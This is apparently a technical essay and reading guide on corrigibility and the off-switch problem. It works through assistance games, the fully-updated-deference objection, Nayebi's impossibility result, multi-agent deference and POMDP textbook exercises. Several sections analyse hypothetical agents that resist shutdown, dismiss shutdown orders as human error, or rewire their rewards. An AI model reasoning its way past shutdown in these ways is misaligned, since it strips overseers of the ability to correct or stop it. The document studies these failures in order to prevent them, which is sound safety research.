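Longer games also give the assistant a reason to ignore the switch. Suppose it can do two chores, and each is worth either 10 or −10 every time. It proposes the first chore and the human presses the switch, so it knows this chore is harmful. In a one-round game it would lose nothing by shutting down. But if nine rounds remain and the second chore is good with probability 0.6, staying on and proposing the second chore is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54, while shutting down is worth 0.

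This assistant disobeys the shutdown command but does not carry out the harmful chore. It disobeys partly because the human has only two answers, so "off" may just mean "not that chore". If she can also say "not that chore, but stay on", the assistant can infer from "off" that the second chore is bad too, and it has no reason to stay on.

The repair depends on her not making mistakes, and a small error rate matters more when more rounds remain. Suppose she always presses the switch when the second chore is bad, but also presses it 5% of the time when the chore is good. After a press, the probability that the second chore is good is 0.03 / 0.43 = 0.07. With one round left, checking with her again is worth 0.7, which is less than the penalty of 1. With nine rounds left, it is worth 6.3, so the assistant stays on and asks.

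### Fully updated deference

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* turns this into a general objection to getting corrigibility from uncertainty. In its example, an AI thinks the true utility function is U₁, U₂ or U₃ and believes people know which. It has begun to pursue U₁ when it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, so it rules out U₁ and assigns a probability of one half to each of the other two.

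Suppose a compromise between U₂ and U₃ would score 40 under either. People left to themselves would score 60, because they know which one is right. If these were the only options, the AI should let people shut it down, even if it is the better planner. But it can also avoid shutdown, study people until it knows whether U₂ or U₃ is right, and then act. If a fully informed AI would score 90 and studying people lowers that by 5, this option would score 85. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

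Arbital argues that making the AI believe it can't learn the true function by watching people would defeat the purpose. Deferring makes sense to the AI only if what people do depends on which function is true, and in that case the AI can learn from their behaviour. If nothing could ever resolve the uncertainty, the AI would maximise the average of the remaining functions, like the assistant in the first section that averaged coffee and tea.

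The original off-switch paper warns about robots with other sources of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) similarly concludes from this warning that an agent's deference depends on both how well calibrated it is and where it can get information.

An obvious reply is that the AI in the example is right. If the true function really is U₂ or U₃, then people get 85 instead of 60 by their own standards, and shutting the AI down would be a mistake. A result in *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, supports part of this reply. They prove that an assistant in a CIRL game does not keep running when a vigilant human would ask it to stop, provided that:

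- the assistant can infer the model's hidden variable from its observations;
- the assistant controls whether it shuts down;
- the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed;
- the assistant knows everything else that the human observes.

So full information need not end obedience. A well-informed assistant stops when stopping is best, and under these conditions the human asks only then.

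Arbital accepts the reply's conditional claim that if designers could write a prior that reliably led to people's true values, they could let the AI learn and trust the result. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can write such a prior, together with a model of human behaviour that lets the AI learn the right answer from the evidence. Suppose the true function is a fourth one that the AI gave zero probability. The AI still expects 85 from staying on, but people might get −50. It would also resist attempts to edit its prior, for the same reason that an AI with a fixed goal resists changes to that goal.

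Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the objection as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Its example is an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about which colour that is.

This seems to me to be the main issue, and it isn't specific to deference, because an assistant with a bad prior is dangerous whether or not it has finished learning. The objection adds the point that an uncertain assistant still needs a good prior. Someone can accept this and still think uncertainty is useful for a long time before the assistant has learned all it can, especially if people keep improving the prior in the meantime.

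### When the prior or the model is wrong

Carey notes that a wrong prior causes the same trouble as the sign error discussed earlier, which was a mistake in the reward function. In the same game, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose that one robot in ten has the right reward function but is certain that θ = 0. It values the risky option at 2, and when the human orders it to shut down, it attributes the order to one of her rare mistakes. It therefore loses 50 in the same 5% of cases as the robot with the sign error, and the expected reward is again negative whatever the human does. If the robot instead gave θ = 1 a prior probability of one in a million, a few repeated orders would outweigh that prior, but only if the robot waited to hear them.

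Checking the robot's model of the human against her behaviour doesn't always help. Milli and colleagues proposed that a robot should obey for a fixed number of steps and then test how well its model predicted the human's orders. If the predictions were poor, the robot obeys from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one and represents both as a single action, a. The human orders the good action every time. The robot records each order as a, which matches its prediction, so it passes the test perfectly. It then acts on its own and performs the bad action in every round. If the good action was shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

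Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove it.

### Nayebi's impossibility result

Nayebi argues that the difficulty lies in using a single reward function at all. The argument uses five criteria that Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. A corrigible agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from pressing the button, doesn't press the button itself, builds only sub-agents that also obey shutdown commands, and otherwise pursues its normal goal. Nayebi's proposition is that no single reward function can meet all five across a certain class of POMDPs, if the agent maximises its expected discounted sum. It has these premises:

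- **Shutdown earns 0 forever.** The agent therefore won't choose to shut down at any belief where continuing has a positive value.
- **The agent can rewire its reward.** One action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest ordinary reward. If ordinary rewards are at most 10 and γ is 0.9, a constant of 21 is worth 210, while no ordinary behaviour is worth more than 100.
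- **Some catastrophic states have positive rewards.** Nayebi adds a route from these states to one that earns half the rewired constant. This still beats every ordinary reward, so the agent heads for the catastrophe.

(The last step needs a problem in which the agent can't rewire, because rewiring would earn even more. One violation is enough for the proposition, though.)

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem, because the premises differ. In the off-switch game, a press of the switch is evidence that continuing has a negative value, so the agent may prefer the 0 it gets from shutting down. A CIRL robot also has nothing to gain from rewiring, since its reward depends on θ and no action changes θ. The proposition also assumes that the designers mistakenly gave catastrophes positive rewards. It is best read as a result about agents whose reward is fixed, mistaken and open to tampering.

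### Rewarding deference directly

Nayebi's alternative adds up the five utilities from the earlier section, with weights large enough that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. The weights in this example satisfy the conditions when the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1:

| Utility | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 43 |
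| Switch access | minus any change in the chance that the switch works | 23 |
| Truthfulness | 1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 22 |
| Low impact | minus the average change in a set of side goals | 21 |
| Task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

An assistant that acts instead of waiting loses 2 × 43 = 86 on deference. It can recover at most 44 on truthfulness, 21 on impact and 20 on the task, for a total of 85. It therefore always waits in the one-round game, no matter how sure it is or how often the human errs. Its deference no longer comes from uncertainty, so it doesn't fade as the assistant becomes more certain.

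Waiting does not guarantee a good outcome. In one of Nayebi's examples, a careless human always approves an action worth −2 when shutdown would be worth −1. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes that the human stops every action she expects to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown has a non-negative expected value.

### The multi-step theorem

The many-round version adds sub-agents, which inherit the five utilities, and a "control meter" that tracks gradual loss of human oversight. Nayebi bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or has an avoidable impact. That probability is zero if the utilities are learned perfectly and planning is perfect, and otherwise it grows in proportion to the errors in learning and planning.

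Nayebi's theorem relies on much stronger assumptions than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes utilities learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem assumes a bound on the largest error over all possible histories. A model can have a small average error and still be badly wrong in the rare situations where someone reaches for the switch.

The discount factor is a more serious restriction. Waiting now may lead the human to switch the assistant off, which affects its rewards in every later round. To outweigh this, each safety margin must exceed

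2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ),

where B_max is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest weighted task reward. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best. In fact the limit is lower. The margin for low impact can't exceed its own weight, and the other three safety weights are all larger, so B_max is more than four times that weight. The condition then requires 8γ / (1 − γ) to be less than 1, so γ must be below 1/9. If 1 − γ is the chance that the process stops after each step, that chance must be almost 90%. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards when γ is larger, but clipping the task reward leaves the safety weights as they are.

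The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows, because it contains the sum of 1/γ^t over all rounds as a factor. With γ = 0.05, this sum is 1 for one round and 168,421 for five.

The guarantee of a net benefit requires the expected task utility in every safe round to be at least B, its maximum possible value. Even then, the formula allows no error. This problem is easier to fix, because it arises from the proof allowing shutdown to be worth as much as B. If shutdown is worth 0, as in the off-switch examples here, the same argument gives a useful bound.

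### Checking an agent that someone has altered

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi also asks whether an inspector could tell if an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. The 2026 workshop version of the paper keeps the theorem that this is undecidable, and the extended version gives the proof. Take any computer program and build an agent that runs it, misbehaves if the program finishes and otherwise does nothing. A general method for recognising safe agents would then also determine whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible. (The earlier undecidability result for POMDPs concerned finding good policies, not inspecting a given agent.)

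The theorem does not rule out checking particular agents, or any agent over a limited number of steps. For a limited number of steps, Nayebi claims there is a fast randomised test for whether the chance of misbehaviour is exactly zero. But the test in the proof runs the agent many times and passes it if the estimated chance is below one quarter, so it would normally pass an agent that misbehaves in 1% of runs.

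### Agents that defer only when alone

An assistant may also have to consider what other assistants will do. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) describes a firm with two advertising campaigns, each run by its own agent. Each agent can launch its campaign, scrap it, or wait for the marketing manager to decide. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are what each campaign would earn alone.

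All parties receive the same payoff, but each agent believes that the value of its own campaign has a mean of 0.48 and the value of the other's has a mean of −0.48, both with a variance of 1. The manager knows the true values but makes mistakes according to the Boltzmann model with β = 1, where a larger β means more mistakes.

For normally distributed beliefs, Agrawal and colleagues prove that a single agent waits exactly when |μ| ≤ σ² / (2β). The limit here is 0.5, so each agent would just about wait if the other had scrapped its campaign. When both campaigns are possible, the agents expect these payoffs, with agent 1's listed first:

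| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can do better by launching. Agent 2 then prefers to launch too, and agent 1 has no reason to go back to waiting. Both launching is the only pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of definite choices from which neither agent would gain by changing alone.

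The change follows from the single-agent formula. Once agent 2 launches, agent 1 chooses between both campaigns and campaign 2 alone, which differ by 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂. Agent 1 expects this difference to be 0.38, with a variance of 0.32, so the limit for waiting falls to 0.16. The shared budget reduces agent 1's uncertainty much more than its expected gain.

If the payoffs added up to u₁ + u₂, the difference would be u₁, as when agent 1 is alone. Agrawal and colleagues prove that in this case agents that defer alone also defer together, regardless of their beliefs or number. Small departures from additivity can break this result. For example, if running both campaigns earns a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean of 0.4 behaves as if its mean were 0.55 and stops waiting.

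*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) describes an earlier model that also produced odd interactions. When two agents were unsure whether their interests conflicted, one of them sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less rational.

The advertising example depends on the manager making mistakes. A manager who never made mistakes would choose the best option still available, so waiting could not lower the payoff, whatever the agents believed about each other's campaigns.

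## Which texts teach this clearly, and in what order

No single text teaches everything the papers on assistance and shutdown use. Most introductions to POMDPs cover single-agent problems in detail but multi-agent problems only briefly, and the standard book on Dec-POMDPs cites other sources for the main proofs. Reading about thirty textbook pages is still enough preparation for the 2016 and 2017 papers.

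### Editions and availability

The 1998 article by Kaelbling and colleagues is free online, and Brown University also hosts their 1996 version. Spaan's *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a chapter in a reinforcement learning handbook, surveys the field, and the draft is free.

Three general textbooks include POMDPs. Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's *Algorithms for Decision Making* (2022) has several chapters on them and is available as a free PDF. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (fourth edition, 2020) is not free. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018) is free but has only a few pages on partial observability.

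Two books are more specialised. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) covers problems with several agents. The free author version lacks the index, the list of notation and the publisher's corrections. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) is the 635-page second edition of a 2016 book, written for graduate students and researchers in engineering, operations research and economics.

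The other recent book is Puterman and Chan's *Markov Decision Processes and Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It was still in production in August 2026, but the preface and first five chapters were free. The book's description lists POMDPs last among the models in the second part, so the free chapters probably stop before them. The description does not mention problems with several decision makers.

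### What each text covers

Chapter numbers for Krishnamurthy are from the first edition.

| Text | Belief sufficiency | Convexity | Complexity | Several agents | Mathematics assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaelbling and colleagues | stated (3.2) | argued from conditional plans (4.1) | running times of exact algorithms (4.3–4.4) | no | basic probability; linear programming for 4.4 |
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | used without proof (20.1) | argued from conditional plans (20.2–20.3) | appendix C | chapters 24–27 | probability, vectors, some programming |
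| Russell and Norvig | explained (17.4) | argued from conditional plans (17.5) | a remark | chapter 18 | basic probability |
| Sutton and Barto | explained (17.3) | no | no | no | basic reinforcement learning |
| Krishnamurthy | derived (7) | proved by induction (7) | brief | social learning, but not Dec-POMDPs | graduate-level probability |
| Oliehoek and Amato | beliefs defined, no proof (2.1.2) | stated for teams (4.3.2) | theorem stated, proof cited (3.5) | the whole book | probability, search methods, basic game theory |
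| Spaan | stated (2.3) | stated (2.4), with the update derived (3.2) | citations only | one pointer (2.2) | MDPs and vectors |

"Argued" means that the text gives the main idea without a formal proof. For a finite horizon, the idea is nearly a full proof. Boutilier (2011) fits the idea on one slide in *CSC2534 Lecture5*.

The sufficiency of the belief state is covered less well. Kaelbling and colleagues state it without proof, citing Åström's 1965 paper and Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 paper. A reader who wants the proof has to read Krishnamurthy or those papers, or work through the backward induction by hand.

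### Which are the clearest?

How clear a text is depends on the reader, so these are opinions.

The article by Kaelbling and colleagues is the best place to start. They work through one small problem, the Tiger problem, from a single decision to an infinite horizon, and show that the agent can act optimally by keeping only a count. If its hearing is 85% reliable, it listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other; at 65%, the difference must be five. The article's main weakness for this purpose is that much of it describes an algorithm few readers will need.

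The book by Kochenderfer and colleagues suits people who learn by running code. Every method comes with a short program and usually a worked example, but the programs are in Julia, and results often appear with little explanation of why they hold.

Russell and Norvig treat POMDPs briefly, but theirs is the only general textbook of the three that also teaches the off-switch game (16.7) and assistance games (18.2). Sutton and Barto are useful mainly to readers coming from deep reinforcement learning, because they describe an agent's state as a summary that it updates after each action and observation, much as a recurrent network does. They don't cover value functions over beliefs, which readers need for the assistance papers.

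Spaan's chapter is concise and derives the alpha vector update carefully, but its survey of learning methods predates deep reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy's book is the most rigorous and the hardest to start with. Many of its examples concern radar and sensing, and it frames problems as minimising costs, so its value functions are concave.

Oliehoek and Amato give precise definitions and good examples, though their notation is heavy. They reduce a Dec-POMDP to a problem with one planner, but that planner observes nothing while the players act, unlike the coordinator in an assistance game. This is their biggest gap, and a reader needs the 2012 paper by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis to fill it.

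### A short route to the 2016 and 2017 papers

This route assumes that the reader knows what a policy, a value function and a discount factor are.

1. Start with sections 2 and 3 of Kaelbling and colleagues, and read Sutton and Barto's section 17.3 if the idea of a belief seems far from deep learning practice. The theorem here is that the belief is a sufficient statistic.

This exercise uses a problem Spaan describes, in which two states look identical to the agent. In the first state, action 1 moves the agent to the other state and earns 1, while action 2 leaves it there and earns −1. In the second state, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and both states are equally likely at the start. How much can the agent earn with and without memory?

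*Answer.* Without memory, the agent can't do better than choosing at random, which earns 0. With memory, it earns 9. The observations carry no information, but action 1 always leaves the agent in the second state, so after one step it knows where it is and can alternate.

2. Continue with sections 4.1, 5.1 and 5.2 of the same article for the convexity of the value function. It leads directly to the result that free information can't hurt.

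*Exercise.* In the Tiger problem, opening the safe door earns 10, opening the tiger's door earns −100 and listening earns −1. Listening indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again. The probability that the tiger is on the left is p. Without discounting, at which values of p does the best plan change with one step left, and at which with two?

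*Answer.* With one step left, they are 0.1 and 0.9. With two, they are 0.02, 0.39, 0.61 and 0.98. Below 0.02, an agent with two steps left can equally well listen first or open the left door first and listen afterwards, since both orders are worth 9 − 110p. The same is true of the right door above 0.98. Kaelbling and colleagues miss these ties when they conclude that the agent should always listen first.

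3. Read Russell and Norvig's sections 16.6 and 16.7, on the value of information and unknown preferences, and then *The Off-Switch Game*. Its Theorem 1 states that a robot loses nothing by waiting for a human who knows U and never errs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* and the game-theoretic analysis by Wängberg and colleagues then add human mistakes.

*Exercise.* U is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 20. How much does the robot gain by waiting? If the human is equally likely to be wrong at every value of U, how often can she be wrong before the robot should act without her?

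*Answer.* Waiting is worth 6.67 and acting is worth 5, so the gain is 1.67. If she is wrong with probability ε, waiting is worth 6.67 − 8.33ε, which falls below 5 when ε is more than 20%.

4. Sections 2.2 and 3.3 of Oliehoek and Amato define a Dec-POMDP and explain why a belief about the state is not enough when other players also act. They are sufficient preparation for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and its Theorem 1, the reduction to a single POMDP. Section 2.2 also states that the players do not observe their rewards. People used to reinforcement learning easily miss this, and Spaan's diagram of a POMDP shows the agent receiving a reward along with each observation.

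*Exercise.* A game has four world states and three possible goals. The human has three actions and the robot has two. How many hidden states and actions does the coordinator have?

   *Answer.* It has 4 × 3 = 12 hidden states and 3³ × 2 = 54 actions.

Carey's reply to the 2016 papers needs no further theory.

### A longer route to the 2025 and 2026 work

The longer route continues from the end of the short one. Its steps depend less on each other, so a reader interested in only one paper can skip to the step that leads to it.

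1. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) needs only Bayes' rule and the short route. The main theorem gives conditions under which one round of reasoning about the other player leads to an optimal pair of policies.

*Exercise.* The human's action is the only good one for her true goal, but one of three good ones for the alternative. She chooses at random among the actions that are good for her goal. What probability must the robot give her true goal before seeing the action if it is to consider both goals equally likely afterwards?

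   *Answer.* The prior must be 1/4. The likelihoods are 1 and 1/3, so the products are 1/4 and 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4.

2. For the coordinator in general, read chapter 3 and section 4.3 of Oliehoek and Amato, followed by Nayyar and colleagues. Because the planner in section 4.3 receives no observations, its belief has to cover the state together with everything each player may have seen. Its value function is still convex, and the book refers readers to Oliehoek and Amato (2014), in *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, for more on the reduction. This step prepares readers for the one-round oversight games of 2026, where each side has private information.

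*Exercise.* In a two-player version of the Tiger problem, the players earn 20 if both open the safe door, −50 if both open the tiger's door, −100 if they open different doors and −2 if both listen. Each player has listened once and heard an independent signal that is 85% accurate, and one step is left. How does the expected reward compare if each player opens a door based on their own signal, if both listen again, and if a planner who has heard both signals makes the best choice for them?

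*Answer.* They earn −12.2 by acting on their own signals and −2 by listening again. The planner earns 12.8 by opening a door when the signals agree and listening when they don't.

3. Complexity comes next. Appendix C of Kochenderfer and colleagues introduces the complexity classes, and section 3.5 of Oliehoek and Amato applies them to teams. Two players who face the Tiger problem for two steps have 729 pairs of policies, and for four steps they have about 2 × 10¹⁴. After this, a reader can follow the proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 63% of the best reward in every assistance game, unless RP = NP.

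*Exercise.* A person has three buttons, and the assistant picks dishes one at a time, each time choosing the dish that suits the most moods not yet covered. What fraction of the best possible number of moods is it guaranteed to cover?

   *Answer.* It covers at least 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, or about 70%.

4. For planning in large problems, read sections 20.1 to 20.5 of Kochenderfer and colleagues and then chapter 22, on planning from the current belief. The theorem to look for is that the estimates of Monte Carlo tree search converge to the optimal values as simulations increase. AssistanceZero's search is much easier to follow once one knows this simpler method.

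The book's chapter on *Exact Belief State Planning* has an example in which a carer can't see whether a baby is hungry, only whether it is crying. The carer can feed the baby, sing to it or ignore it. The exercise is to work out the value of each action one step ahead when hunger has probability 0.5, using the two alpha vectors given in the example.

   *Answer.* Feeding is worth −11.8, ignoring −13.9 and singing −14.0, so the carer should feed the baby.

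5. Read Renou and Venel's statement of Blackwell's theorem before the 2024 papers by Garber and colleagues and by Emmons and colleagues, which much of the later work builds on. The first result to learn is that some optimal pair has the assistant always wait if the human's observation already contains everything relevant in the assistant's.

*Exercise.* If the payoff of running legacy code on version 2.0 in the file-deletion game changes from −1 to −4, what is the best pair of policies?

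The answer is that the user allows the action only on version 2.0, while the assistant waits with modern code and switches itself off with legacy code. The expected payoff is 5/4, whereas an assistant that always waited would earn at most 1/4.

6. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026) also needs Nash equilibrium, which chapter 24 of Kochenderfer and colleagues covers. Its theorem on additive payoffs gives conditions under which agents that defer alone also defer together.

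*Exercise.* In the advertising example, let the two campaigns together earn 0.5u₁ + 0.5u₂. If agent 2 launches its campaign, should agent 1 wait for the manager?

No. Launching changes the payoff by 0.5u₁ − 0.5u₂, which agent 1 expects to be 0.48 with a variance of 0.5. With β = 1, agent 1 should wait only if the expected change is at most 0.25.

### What to skip at first

Readers can leave Kalman filters and most other methods for continuous states until later. These methods take up much of chapter 19 of Kochenderfer and colleagues (sections 19.3 to 19.7), but in most assistance papers the belief is a finite list of probabilities that one can update with a sum. The particle filter is the one method in this group worth learning earlier, before Monte Carlo tree search.

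The best-known continuous case can also mislead newcomers into thinking that uncertainty doesn't affect which action is best. If the dynamics are linear, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic, the optimal agent acts as if the mean of its belief were the true state. An assistant that did this would have no reason to ask a question or wait for a human.

Readers can also safely skip the exact solvers, including the witness algorithm (section 4.4 of Kaelbling and colleagues) and incremental pruning (section 3.3.2 of Spaan). The theorems about assistance depend on alpha vectors existing, not on how quickly a program can find them. Kaelbling and colleagues report that the witness algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

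Chapters 5 to 7 of Oliehoek and Amato cover approximate methods and infinite horizons for teams. Few of the assistance papers use this material, since most reduce the game to a single POMDP or study only one round. The third part of Krishnamurthy's first edition shows how to find the shape of an optimal policy without computing the policy. The results rely on added assumptions about the model, so a reader should first learn the theory without them.
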